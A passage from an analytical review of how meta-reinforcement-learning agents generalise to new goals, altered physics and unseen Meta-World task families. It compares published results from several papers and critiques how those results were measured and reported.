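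| Experiment | Agent | Return, familiar directions | Return, new directions | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-DT, 5 training runs | Meta-DT | 412 | 413 | 100% |
| | Average of four rivals | 264 | 195 | 74% |
| Temporal consistency, 6 runs | New agent | 756 | 411 | 54% |
| | FOCAL | 678 | 369 | 54% |
| | CSRO | 699 | 399 | 57% |
| MetaSTAR, 3 runs | MetaSTAR | 269 | 59 | 22% |
| | FOCAL | 75 | 0 | 0% |
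| | CSRO | 143 | −7 | Below zero |
| | CORRO | 136 | −40 | Below zero |

**Meta-DT** scored no lower on unseen directions than on familiar ones, whereas an ant that ran in the nearest trained direction at its usual speed would have scored about 371. Meta-DT may therefore have learned to aim into the quarter of the circle missing from its training, though running faster in a slightly wrong direction could produce the same return. However, the two scores come from separately trained agents, since the one tested on familiar directions had trained on goals from the whole circle. The stored data may also have limited both scores, because it came from policies only a third to a half as good as expert ones, and an agent that has learned to run slowly loses less return when its goal moves. With 30% expert data in the mix, Meta-DT scored 908 on familiar directions.

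The four rivals kept 74% between them. That is less than an ant would keep by always running in the nearest trained direction, but more than by always running along the same edge. Even so, the weakest two scored only 142 and 149.

**MetaSTAR** scored best of the agents listed from its experiment, but it lost far more than a failure to extrapolate the direction would explain. This holds for almost any way of dividing the circle into training and test directions. Even if training had covered only one continuous quarter of the circle, with the test directions spread evenly over the rest, an ant that chose the nearest trained direction would have kept 30%, compared with MetaSTAR's 22%. MetaSTAR reached its level on the new directions within the first episode and stayed there over the next four, so further experience did not help.

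CORRO's return was negative, so the ant would have done better by standing still. Leaving aside any penalty for effort, it moved away from its target overall.

CSRO kept 57% of its score in one experiment and none in another, and FOCAL's results differ almost as much. The experiments used different stored data and different ways of collecting experience at meta-testing, so each percentage applies only to the conditions under which it was measured.

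The ant result of Nakhaei and colleagues is also hard to interpret, because the training range they give, −π to π, already covers the whole circle. The test ranges, π to 1.5π and −1.5π to −π, therefore repeat directions from training. If these figures are right, the agents lost nearly half their score on directions they had trained on, for some unknown reason. A misprint seems more likely, but then we do not know how far the test directions were from training. Either way, we cannot use the 54% to measure extrapolation.

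The MetaSTAR experiment also tested running speeds. Dividing the returns by the usual 200 steps converts them to errors in speed, though these are slightly too high if the environment also penalises effort. The doubling of MetaSTAR's error mentioned in the previous section was a rise from about 0.27 to 0.54 metres per second, while CORRO's error rose from 0.38 to 1.07. An agent capped at the nearest trained speed would have an error equal to the average distance between that speed and the test speeds. Capping could therefore explain CORRO's result only if the test speeds were, on average, more than a metre per second outside the training range, which would be a long way on a benchmark where target speeds usually run from 0 to 3.

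In a harder version of the task, the cheetah receives a reward only when its speed is close to the target. On the new speeds, CORRO's return fell from 214 to 18, so it kept only 8%. MetaSTAR kept 53% and FOCAL 63%, though MetaSTAR still scored higher on the new speeds, with 142 against FOCAL's 119. A capped agent would get no reward on targets well above its top speed, and since every speed it tried would give the same result, it couldn't tell whether to speed up or slow down.

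### Between trained speeds and beyond them

Nakhaei and colleagues also tested three robots at speeds in gaps between the training speeds. Their cheetah trained at speeds of up to 2 and from 6 to 10, in both directions, and was then tested at speeds between 2 and 6. In another set of tests, the target speeds were below or above all the training speeds, and the length of part of the robot's body could also change.

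Scores on tasks in the gaps within the training range were close to scores on familiar tasks, but agents lost more when they had to extrapolate beyond that range. All scores come from the agents' first episode, when the context updates at every step. The table shows speeds without their direction, and its last column gives the lowest and highest shares among five rival agents.

| Robot | Trained speeds | Test speeds | New agent, familiar | New agent, test | New agent, retained | Rivals, retained |
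|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0–2, 6–10 | 2–6 | 706 | 756 | 107% | 108–136% |
| Finger | 0–3, 9–15 | 3–9 | 943 | 948 | 101% | 94–110% |
| Walker | 0–1, 3–5 | 1–3 | 786 | 773 | 98% | 100–114% |
| Cheetah, length varies | 3–8 | 1, 2, 9, 10 | 935 | 866 | 93% | 95–101% |
| Finger, length varies | 5–10 | 3, 4, 11, 12 | 972 | 887 | 91% | 84–92% |
| Walker, length varies | 2–4.5 | 1, 1.5, 5, 5.5 | 937 | 788 | 84% | 69–81% |

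The finger is a jointed robot that spins an object, so its speeds are rates of rotation. The walker has two legs.

All six agents did better on the cheetah's new speeds than on its familiar ones. The new tasks were probably easier, since the new speeds averaged 4 and the trained ones 5.7, so good generalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without scores from an informed agent, a share of 107% suggests that the gap did little harm but does not show that the agent lost nothing.

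Distance from the trained speeds does not alone explain why the extrapolation tests were harder. For the cheetah, the nearest trained speed was 1 away on average in the gaps and 1.5 away in the extrapolation test. For the finger, the average distance was 1.5 in both tests, yet the new agent kept 101% of its score in the gaps and 91% beyond the training range.

The change in body length could explain some or all of that difference, since only the extrapolation tests included it. A cleaner experiment would keep the body fixed, train an agent on one set of speeds, and then test it both on speeds in a gap within that set and on speeds beyond its range.

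Half of the extrapolated speeds are also slower than any in training. A cheetah trained on speeds from 3 to 8 has to infer an unfamiliar target to run at speed 1, but it does not need more power. Averaging the results for slow and fast targets could hide a larger loss on the fast ones, and only the fast ones resemble the test by Fakoor and colleagues. The cheetah's losses were small in any case, and two of the five rival methods lost nothing.

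The ant does not fit the pattern so well. Its missing directions form an arc of a circle, so there are trained directions on both sides. The agent never receives the target angle as a number, so it cannot tell from its observations that 2π lies beyond 1.5π. The new directions are therefore closer to the gaps in the cheetah's training range than to speeds past the end of it. Meta-DT's score is what this comparison would predict, but MetaSTAR, FOCAL, CSRO and CORRO lost most or all of theirs.

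## How much is lost when the physics changes?

Unlike a new goal, new physics changes what an agent's motor commands do. If the cheetah's torso becomes heavier or one of its motors fails, the agent has to detect the change from how its body responds and then move differently, often before it falls. The reward helps little, because running slowly has many possible causes.

Researchers have changed masses, friction and motor strength, disabled or reversed joints, and moved agents from simulators to real robots. The losses range from less than a fifth of the score to almost all of it, and agents with memory have often done no better than policies without it.

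### Six control problems with altered physics

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built a common benchmark in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because earlier papers had each used their own tasks. Four of its six problems are simple: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and holding a single pendulum upright (Pendulum). In the other two, a half-cheetah or a one-legged hopper has to walk 20 metres.

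Every problem has a default version with fixed physics, a random version that draws its parameters from a range around the default, and an extreme version that draws them from above or below that range. The cheetah's motor power, for example, is 0.90 by default, between 0.70 and 1.10 in the random version, and either 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 in the extreme one. Its torso density and joint friction also vary, and in the extreme version all three parameters lie outside their random ranges.

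Packer and colleagues trained each agent for 15,000 episodes. They used two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, to train memoryless policies and recurrent policies that clear their hidden state after every episode. They also used both algorithms to train RL², splitting the 15,000 episodes into 7,500 trials of two episodes each. At test time, only the second episode of an RL² trial counted, so the agent had one episode to learn about the physics. The table gives success rates averaged over the six problems and five runs.

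| Agent | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no memory | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| A2C, recurrent | 81.3% | 72.2% | 60.8% |
| PPO, no memory | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| PPO, recurrent | 26.5% | 41.0% | 21.6% |
| RL²-A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL²-PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

The interpolation score comes from agents that trained and were tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean of three success rates:

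$$\text{extrapolation} = \left( S_{D \to R} \times S_{D \to E} \times S_{R \to E} \right)^{1/3}$$

Here D, R and E are the default, random and extreme versions, and the arrow runs from the training version to the test version. Only R→E tests what meta-training is meant to teach, because an agent trained on the default version has practised a single task and had no reason to learn to identify another. The interpolation and extrapolation columns therefore mix differently trained agents, so dividing 33.5 by 46.3 does not give the share of performance retained. A geometric mean is also zero if any of its parts is zero.

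### Did RL² fail to extrapolate or fail to learn?

RL²-PPO never succeeded on the default version of four of the six problems. RL²-A2C never succeeded with the default hopper and reached the top of the default hill in only 0.3% of episodes. These failures make the low averages weaker evidence about extrapolation, because a task can't be used to measure how well an agent handles unfamiliar physics if the agent can't do it under familiar physics.

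Much of the poor performance came from training a recurrent network on long trials. When Packer and colleagues shortened the trials to one episode, RL²-A2C's interpolation score rose from 46.3% to 65.2% and its extrapolation score from 33.5% to 55.8%. With five episodes per trial, the scores were 41.1% and 28.0%. On CartPole, shortening trials from two episodes to one raised the interpolation score from 0.06% to 100%. PPO's ordinary recurrent policy did about as badly as RL²-PPO, so PPO had trouble with recurrent networks in general.

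Pendulum allows a fairer comparison, because RL²-A2C learned it fully. The pendulum's length and mass ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 in the random version and went down to 0.5 or up to 1.5 in the extreme one. RL²-A2C scored 99.8% on interpolation and 81.8% on extrapolation. The recurrent A2C policy extrapolated about as well, at 79.6%, and the policy without memory did better, at 90.3%. All three agents also learned the cheetah task at default settings, and their extrapolation scores on it were between 40% and 43%. Remembering an earlier episode brought no clear benefit on either problem.

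A policy without memory can cope with varied physics if it moves in a way that suits most bodies. In videos of the cheetah, Packer and colleagues noticed that agents trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took short, stiff strides. This gait was slower but seemed to resist falls better.

On MountainCar, several agents scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation. A2C without memory, for example, scored 84.1% on interpolation and 89.7% on extrapolation. The largest parts of the extreme range give the car a strong push, which gets it up the hill in fewer steps.

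### Better-tuned recurrent agents

*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, by Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, challenged the view that recurrent agents do badly on such problems. Their agent uses separate recurrent networks to choose actions and estimate their value, and trains with TD3, which reuses stored data. They ran it four times on two of the six problems. EPOpt-PPO, in the table below, is a policy without memory that Packer and colleagues trained first on all episodes, then only on the 10% with the lowest rewards.

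| Agent | Cheetah, interpolation | Cheetah, extrapolation | Hopper, interpolation | Hopper, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL²-A2C | 62.5% | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, no memory | 95.0% | 38.5% | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| EPOpt-PPO, no memory | 99.3% | 53.4% | 80.8% | 21.4% |
| Tuned recurrent agent | 98.9% | 65.6% | 75.7% | 29.9% |

Good tuning fixed the failure to learn, and the recurrent agent had the highest extrapolation score on both robots. It still did much worse outside the training range than inside it, especially on the hopper. The comparison with the older agents is also less exact than it looks in the table. Ni and colleagues describe extrapolation as training on a narrow range and testing on a separate one, which does not fit all three of Packer's pairings, so they may have computed the score differently. They also chose their agent's design based on its results on this benchmark.

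Unlike RL², the version of Ni and colleagues' agent that worked best received only a sequence of observations, without past actions or rewards. It trained on sequences of 64 steps. Cutting these to five steps raised the hopper's extrapolation score from 29% to 42%, so a longer memory didn't help there. Ni and colleagues singled out this case because the change made such a large difference, so it may not be typical.

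On the hopper, the recurrent agent also extrapolated about as well as an agent that received the true power, density and friction as inputs, so working out the physics was probably not the main obstacle. Even with the correct values, a policy may control the hopper poorly if it never trained under those physics. However, Ni and colleagues did not tune the informed agent separately and expected that doing so would improve it, which weakens this evidence.

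### Faults missing from training

A broken motor changes the physics more abruptly than a somewhat heavier torso does. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, designed two agents for such faults. Instead of a policy, each learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At every step, the agent

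1. adapts its model to the last 16 or 32 steps of experience;
2. uses the model to predict what would follow from a thousand or more candidate sequences of actions;
3. acts on the most promising ones, then plans again from the new state.

The planner already has the reward rule, so the agent only needs to work out the physics. ReBAL keeps its weights fixed and adapts its model through the hidden state of a recurrent network. GrBAL takes a gradient step from its meta-trained weights and returns to those weights before the next step.

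In simulation, Nagabandi and colleagues trained a cheetah with one randomly chosen joint disabled, then disabled a joint that had always worked in training. They did the same with the legs of a four-legged ant. They also trained a cheetah on gentle slopes and tested it on a steep hill. Every agent had the equivalent of only 1.5 to 3 hours of real-world training data. The two new agents, GrBAL and ReBAL, both beat a model that never adapted and an ordinary model that took gradient steps at test time, and GrBAL generally did better than ReBAL. The scores were relative to an agent trained without a data limit on the test environment itself, so they don't measure how much performance each agent lost by leaving its training range.

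The small data budget favoured the new agents. On the crippled ant, they scored lower than a version of MAML that learns a policy directly, given about a thousand times more data. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) also found that the ordinary algorithms PPO and SAC outperformed GrBAL and ReBAL on comparable faults. The paper questioned whether meta-training suits this problem, since real faults are varied and unpredictable and may differ substantially from those in the training distribution.

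**Reversed joints.** Mendonca and colleagues, whose agent MIER was described in the previous section, reversed the direction of some of a robot's joints. The cheetah has six joints. In training, they reversed three of the first five, which gives ten combinations. At meta-testing, they reversed the sixth and two of the others, which gives ten more. The ant trained with four of its first seven joints reversed and was tested with the eighth and three others reversed. Each agent received 400 steps, or two episodes, of experience with each new combination.

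In most tests of altered physics, the change itself may limit performance. A heavy robot, for example, may be unable to run as fast as a light one whatever the agent does. But a robot with reversed joints can run exactly as well as before if the agent reverses the commands to those joints, so any loss here is due to the agent. The test tasks reverse the same number of joints as the training tasks, and differ only in reversing the sixth or eighth joint, which worked normally in every training task.

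On the cheetah, PEARL did badly, and MIER did substantially better than PEARL, MAML and GrBAL even when it adjusted only its context. On the ant, this context-only version of MIER performed about as well as PEARL, and MIER did better than PEARL only when it also fine-tuned its policy on relabelled experience.

### Moderate and extreme changes

In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) tested how quickly performance falls as the body differs more from those in training. Their half-cheetah trained with its mass and joint damping multiplied by factors between 0.75 and 1.25. Moderate tests used factors of 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6, and extreme tests used 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.8.

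Lee and colleagues' method, CaDM, uses an encoder to turn the last five or ten steps into a context of ten numbers. One network uses the context to predict the next states, and another uses it to predict the preceding ones. Lee and colleagues added the backward predictions to keep the context from fitting only the forward physics of the training bodies. Either a planner or an ordinary policy can then use the context.

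The table gives average returns on the half-cheetah over five runs. The agents listed above PPO plan with a learned model and have access to the reward function. "PPO with PEARL's encoder" uses only the encoder, applied to recent steps within an episode, so it is not the full PEARL agent.

| Agent | Training range | Moderate | Extreme | Retained, moderate | Retained, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
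| Single model, no adaptation | 1,561 | 1,027 | 687 | 66% | 44% |
| ReBAL | 1,087 | 658 | 397 | 61% | 36% |
| Ensemble of models | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 | 46% | 33% |
| Ensemble with CaDM | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 | 86% | 56% |
| PPO, no memory | 2,043 | 808 | 574 | 40% | 28% |
| PPO with PEARL's encoder | 1,585 | 642 | 462 | 41% | 29% |
| PPO with CaDM | 2,652 | 1,224 | 1,021 | 46% | 39% |

Every agent lost more in the extreme tests than in the moderate ones. PEARL's encoder did not noticeably protect PPO, which kept almost the same share of its performance with or without it. CaDM helped, but mainly when combined with the ensemble. The returns of all the PPO agents varied widely between runs.

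The altered cheetahs can run much faster than most of the agents made them run. In the extreme tests, the ensemble with CaDM had a higher return than the plain ensemble had in the training range, and ten times the return of PPO with PEARL's encoder. Some loss might be unavoidable if very heavy, stiff cheetahs can't run as fast, but this explains little of the difference between agents.

The results on other robots were less regular. On a cheetah with one randomly crippled motor, PPO with PEARL's encoder had the highest training score of the five PPO agents (2,921) but the lowest score in the extreme tests (546). ReBAL scored higher in the extreme tests on the same robot (833) than in training (702). On a slim humanoid, however, ReBAL's score fell from 1,206 in training to 86 in the moderate tests. It kept 7% of its training score, while the single model without adaptation kept 90%.

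ReBAL therefore did worse than a non-adapting model in some of these tests, although Nagabandi and colleagues had found the opposite. GrBAL did worse still. Lee and colleagues used the public reference code for both agents, but the robots' faults, the planner and the amount of data differed from the original experiments. GrBAL barely learned to move the half-cheetah even in the training range, where its return was 117, so its low scores again reflect poor learning more than poor extrapolation.

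### Real robots

Nagabandi and colleagues also tried GrBAL on a small six-legged robot. They collected 30 minutes of data on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf) and then had the robot follow set paths. On those surfaces, adaptation made almost no difference. Averaged over the 12 combinations of surface and path, the penalty for straying from the path was 4.23 for GrBAL and 4.24 for a model that did not adapt.

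GrBAL followed the paths much more closely than the non-adapting model when the researchers removed a leg, tilted the ground, attached a load or introduced an error into the measured position, none of which had occurred in training. Tests on only the three training surfaces would have missed this benefit of adaptation. However, GrBAL changes its weights as it runs, and the researchers did not try the recurrent ReBAL on the robot, so this result does not show that an agent with fixed weights would cope equally well.

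OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) tested recurrent policies with fixed weights on a real, human-like robot hand. The policies trained entirely in simulation, under physics that varied between episodes. In a simpler task than the cube, the hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. The table shows the average number of successes per trial, over 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

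| Range of physics in training | Simulation | Real hand | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 6% |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 | 7% |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 | 9% |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 | 33% |
| Automatic, XL | 45.0 | 16.0 | 36% |
| Automatic, XXL | 46.7 | 32.0 | 69% |

The policy with hand-chosen ranges and the one with large automatic ranges trained for the same time and scored almost equally in simulation, yet the second had five times as many successes on the real hand. The simulated tests used the hand-chosen ranges, which favoured the first policy. The limit of 50 successes holds down the best simulated scores, so those policies appear to keep a larger share of their performance on the real hand. The real hand differs from the simulator in many ways at once, so these figures measure the combined loss rather than the effect of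 any one parameter. The XL and XXL policies also trained for longer and with more computing power, so their wider ranges may not be the only reason they did better.

The best Rubik's cube policy completed a full scramble of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials on the real robot hand. It got at least halfway in six. OpenAI then put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand had not trained on any of these disturbances, but it could still turn the cube and rotate its faces under all of them. OpenAI did not measure how much worse it did.

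OpenAI examined what the policy's memory contributed in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4, as expected if the policy was learning about its particular hand and cube. A small network that took the policy's hidden state as input predicted correctly more than 80% of the time whether the cube was larger than average. Its predictions about the cube's mass were right only 50–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the cube.

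After the tenth and thirtieth flips, the researchers either cleared the policy's memory or left it intact and drew new physics from the training range. Clearing the memory slowed the next flips but caused few failures. Changing the physics caused more failures. OpenAI attributes this to the policy continuing to act as if the old physics applied. If so, an outdated memory can do more harm than an empty one. In both cases the policy recovered over the following flips.

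Disabling a random joint was the closest of these tests to a new kind of physics. The failure rate jumped and then fell gradually, but even policies that had the broken joint from the start never performed as well as those with an intact hand. Policies whose joint broke partway through did slightly worse still. OpenAI suggested that their memory might have become fixed on the intact hand, or that they had at least ten fewer flips to learn about the fault.

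## Can agents solve kinds of manipulation task they never trained on?

Changing the goal or the physics leaves the kind of task the same, since the cheetah still has to run. In a new task family, the agent may need a movement it has never practised, such as pulling a handle when it has only pushed one. Most of the evidence on new families comes from Meta-World, Yu and colleagues' benchmark of robot-arm tasks. In their 2021 results, RL² succeeded in 87% of attempts on the ten families it trained on and in 36% on five new ones. A 2026 agent later passed 50% on new families, but it could see where the goal was, which makes the test easier.

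### Fifty task families for one arm

Meta-World simulates a robot arm with a gripper at a table. Each action consists of three numbers that move the gripper and a fourth that opens or closes its fingers. In the current version, which McLean and colleagues describe, the agent observes 39 numbers. They cover the gripper's position and opening, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same quantities one step earlier, and three coordinates reserved for the goal. An attempt succeeds if the object ends up within a small distance of its target, such as 5 centimetres.

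Each of the benchmark's 50 "tasks" is a task family, since the positions of objects and goals vary within it. Yu and colleagues varied them deliberately, because if every door stood in one place and every drawer in another, an agent could memorise which object was where and would not have to identify the one in front of it.

Meta-World has three settings for meta-reinforcement learning:

- **ML1** uses a single family. The agent trains on 50 arrangements of the object and goal and then faces ten others, so the test is interpolation.
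- **ML10** trains the agent on ten families and tests it on five others.
- **ML45** trains it on 45 families and tests it on the remaining five.

In ML10 and ML45, the agent has to work out from experience which family it faces.

The ML10 test families are closing a door, opening a drawer, sweeping a puck into a hole, placing a puck on a shelf and pulling a lever. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training families with a similar structure, such as opening a door, closing a drawer and sweeping a puck off the table. A good ML10 score would therefore show transfer to closely related families, but would not show that an agent can learn an arbitrary new skill. ML45 holds out a different five families, including locking and unlocking a door, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on ML10.

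Each test set has only five families, so each family accounts for 20 percentage points of the score. An agent that always closes the door but fails every other task scores 20%.

### RL², PEARL and MAML on new families

Yu and colleagues published their first results in 2019 and new ones in 2021, after changing the benchmark. The table shows success rates for both versions. Each retained share is the test rate divided by the training rate.

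| Version | Agent | ML10, training | ML10, new | ML10, retained | ML45, training | ML45, new | ML45, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RL² | 50% | 10% | 20% | 43.2% | 20% | 46% |
| 2019 | PEARL | 42.8% | 0% | 0% | 11.4% | 30% | 264% |
| 2019 | MAML | 25% | 36% | 144% | 21.1% | 23.9% | 113% |
| 2021 | RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 41% | 70% | 33.3% | 48% |
| 2021 | PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 56% | 14.5% | 22% | 152% |
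| 2021 | MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 71% | 40.7% | 39.9% | 98% |

In 2021, RL² learned the training families far better than the other agents, but its success rate also fell the most on new families, by 51 points on ML10 and 37 on ML45. MAML, which updates its weights by gradient steps on the new task, dropped almost nothing on ML45. However, it succeeded in only 41% of attempts on its training families, so its success rate had less room to fall.

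PEARL's retained share of 152% on ML45 is uninformative for the same reason. Its training rate of 14.5% is equivalent to mastering six or seven of the 45 families, and its test rate of 22% to mastering just over one of the five new ones. A single easy family in the test set could therefore account for nearly all of the test rate. The share probably exceeds 100% because the new families were easier for PEARL, on average, than the ones it trained on.

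Success rates on the training families are low because it is hard to learn many skills at once. Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can learn the families one at a time. But when Yu and colleagues trained one such algorithm, SAC, on ten families together in 2019, it succeeded in only 39.5% of attempts, even though they told it which family it faced and kept the positions fixed. A version with a separate output layer for each family reached 88% on those ten, but only 36% on all 50. So some of the failures of meta-reinforcement-learning agents on new families come from not having learned the families they trained on.

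The 2021 figures are also higher than ordinary averages would be, because each averages the maximum success rates from ten training runs. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 30% throughout training and each evaluation has a standard error of 5 points. The best of 20 independent evaluations will then be about 39% on average. Scores on five test families probably fluctuate more than scores on ten or 45 training families, so taking the maximum may raise test scores more than training scores and thus increase the retained share.

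The 2021 paper also has a discrepancy between its results table and its text. In the table, RL² scored 35.8% and MAML 31.6% on the new ML10 families, but the text swaps the two figures. The percentages above follow the table. A four-point difference between two maxima would be weak evidence for ranking the agents in either order.

### A change of rewards that nobody documented

Between 2019 and 2021, the best-performing algorithm on new task families changed from MAML to RL² on ML10 and from PEARL to MAML on ML45. RL²'s success rate on the new ML10 families rose from 10% to 36%, although it was nominally the same algorithm on the same benchmark.

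McLean and colleagues traced part of the difference to the rewards. The benchmark's developers had replaced its reward rules without documenting the change, and later papers had compared scores obtained under different rules. The original rules (V1) adapted a single rule for picking up and placing an object by removing the steps that other families did not need. For some families, even an agent that maximised the resulting reward would not succeed often. The newer rules (V2) are mostly written separately for each family and give between 0 and 10 per step. With them, the ordinary algorithm PPO can learn at least 45 of the 50 families individually to a success rate of about 90%.

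McLean and colleagues then trained MAML and RL² with both the old and the new rewards. They used ten training runs, gave the agents ten episodes to adapt to each test task, and compared interquartile means. RL² did much worse with the old rewards, about as badly as in 2019. With the new rewards, they found no statistically significant difference between RL² and MAML. MAML did about equally well with both.

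The likely reason is that RL² receives the previous reward as an input. Under the old rules, rewards varied greatly in size between families, and nothing rescaled them before they entered the network. MAML uses rewards only to calculate its gradient steps, and the calculation keeps those steps at a moderate size. RL²'s 10% score in 2019 therefore reflects badly scaled inputs more than the difficulty of new task families.

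However, the rewards do not explain every change. MAML's success rate on new ML45 families rose from 24% to 40% between the two versions, even though McLean and colleagues found it insensitive to the reward rules. The observations also grew from nine numbers in 2019 to 39 in the current version, and the use of maxima may have raised the later scores.

### Does training on more families help?

PEARL's success rate on task families it hadn't trained on rose from 0% on ML10 to 30% on ML45. In 2019, Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that more training families had helped PEARL find the structure they share, but that is doubtful because PEARL succeeded in only 11% of attempts on the ML45 training families.

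McLean and colleagues tested whether MAML does better with more training families, adding a 25-family setting between ML10 and ML45. It performed about equally well with 10, 25 or 45 families. This is evidence against a large benefit from quadrupling the number of families, at least for MAML. But ML10 and ML45 use different test families, so a harder test could hide a benefit from broader training. MAML also learned its training families poorly, which may have limited how much it could gain from having more of them.

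McLean and colleagues consider even 45 task families relatively few. They argue that future benchmarks should fill the gap between ML1, which varies only positions, and ML10 and ML45 by including a wider range of tasks that combine skills in different ways.

### Which new families can agents solve?

An average over five test families can hide large differences between them. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports MAML's results for each family. After 300 rounds of meta-training, MAML closed doors in 42% of attempts, swept the puck into the hole in 20% and opened drawers in 4%. It never placed the puck on the shelf or pulled the lever. Its average was 13.2%, compared with 21% on the training families.

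The paper attributes the successes to similarity between training and test task families, since MAML had learned to open doors (80% success) and, less reliably, to sweep (25%). Similarity alone does not predict the results, however, because MAML closed drawers in 55% of attempts during training but could hardly open them.

Transfer may be easier from opening to closing than from closing to opening. McLean and colleagues class closing a door and closing a drawer as tasks that only require applying force to an object, while opening a drawer also requires grasping. An agent that can open a door has already learned more than it needs to close one, but an agent that has learned to close a drawer by pushing it has not practised grasping the handle. Closing a door may also be easy in itself, because pushing in roughly the right place will sometimes work.

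MAML's success rate on new task families rose early in meta-training, then fell as the agent specialised in the training families. Reporting the maximum can hide this decline, because the best test score may come from early in training and the best training score from late in training. MAML's final success rate of 13.2% is much lower than the 31.6% that Yu and colleagues reported, although the two studies may also differ in training length and settings.

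Memory-based agents have succeeded on the same two families. In *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, Shala, Biedenkapp and Grabocka (2024) trained HTrMRL, an agent with two transformers. The first condenses a short sequence of steps from each of several episodes, and the second compares the condensed episodes. With K episodes and S steps from each, the computation for attention grows as S² + K², compared with S²K² for a single transformer processing all the steps. An earlier transformer agent, TrMRL, uses only the five most recent steps.

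Shala and colleagues show HTrMRL completing tasks from two of the five new ML10 families, closing the door and sweeping the puck into the hole. An agent that always succeeded on these two families and failed on the other three would score 40%, more than any of the 2021 agents scored on new families. Each of those agents could therefore have reached its average without succeeding on more than two families.

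### METTA's two memories

Najar and colleagues reported that their agent, METTA, had success rates above 50% on the new families of both ML10 and ML45. Success on only two of a benchmark's five new families would give a rate of at most 40%, so METTA must have succeeded at least sometimes on a third family.

METTA uses one memory within an episode and another across episodes. The within-episode memory is a small two-layer network f with weights 𝓜. At each step, METTA turns the four inputs that RL² also receives into three vectors, k, v and q. It then changes the memory's weights by one gradient step:

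$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_{\mathcal{M}} \, \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t \right\|^2$$

The step makes the memory slightly better at producing v_t when it receives k_t, so the weights gradually store associations between the two. The step size η_t and the rules that produce k, v and q are learned in meta-training. METTA then feeds q_t into the updated memory, and the output describes the episode so far.

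When an episode ends, METTA saves the last of these outputs as a summary and resets 𝓜 to its learned starting values. In later episodes, an attention layer selects the saved summaries most relevant to the current situation and combines them with the current output. The policy receives the result as context, along with the current state. During meta-testing, only the weights in 𝓜 change, so 𝓜 plays the same role as the hidden state in RL².

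Najar and colleagues trained METTA five times and compared it with RL², MAML, PEARL, VariBAD and three transformer agents: TrMRL, ECET and AMAGO. Training trials had five episodes of 500 steps, and test trials had 25 episodes. METTA led by up to about 40 points on the new task families.

Najar and colleagues gave all the agents the same small amount of meta-training experience, and ran the other agents with the default settings from each one's own code. Some of them might have matched METTA with longer training or better settings. The results therefore show that METTA learns to handle the new families with less experience, but they are less conclusive about how the agents would rank after full training.

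### Could the agents see the goal?

In Najar and colleagues' ML1 experiments, the agents did not receive the goal's coordinates and had to find the goal by trial and error. In their ML10 and ML45 experiments, the observation included the coordinates. They call this the standard convention among the agents they compared. However, McLean and colleagues write that the goal is "zeroed out" in meta-reinforcement learning, meaning that the environment replaces its coordinates with zeros. They make no exception for ML10 or ML45.

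The official documentation does not specify whether ML10 and ML45 hide the goal positions. Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* states that ML1 hides them, but for ML10 and ML45 it mentions only that the agent is not told which task family it faces. Shala and colleagues describe the three settings in the same way. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* explains that users can choose between two versions of every environment, one that shows the goal's coordinates and one that replaces them with zeros. Two research groups could therefore both report a score on ML10 after running different tests.

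Whether the agent can see the target's coordinates matters because they reveal much of what it would otherwise have to infer. For example, the target lies in front of the handle when a drawer has to be opened and behind it when the drawer has to be closed. An agent that has learned to move objects towards the given coordinates can attempt a new family of tasks straight away. If it sees only zeros in place of the coordinates, it has to learn from the rewards which way to move the object.

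METTA's observations included the goal, so its 50% is not comparable with scores from tests that hide the goal, including any that follow the convention McLean and colleagues describe. Hiding the goal would probably lower METTA's score. But the visible goal does not explain METTA's lead over the other agents in the same experiments, because they all received the same observations.

Najar and colleagues also change the usual meaning of a trial. All episodes in their ML10 and ML45 trials belong to one family, but the positions of the object and goal may change between episodes. An agent can reuse what it has learned about the kind of object and how it moves, but remembering the goal's previous position may not help.

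### Does METTA adapt to new families or reuse old skills?

An agent can succeed on a new task family by adapting during the trial, or because a skill from training works from the start. Najar and colleagues indirectly tested which of these explains success by disabling parts of METTA.

They first trained a version whose within-episode memory always keeps its starting weights, so within an episode the agent responds only to its latest input, although it still has summaries of earlier episodes. On the new ML10 families, this version did about as well as the full agent.

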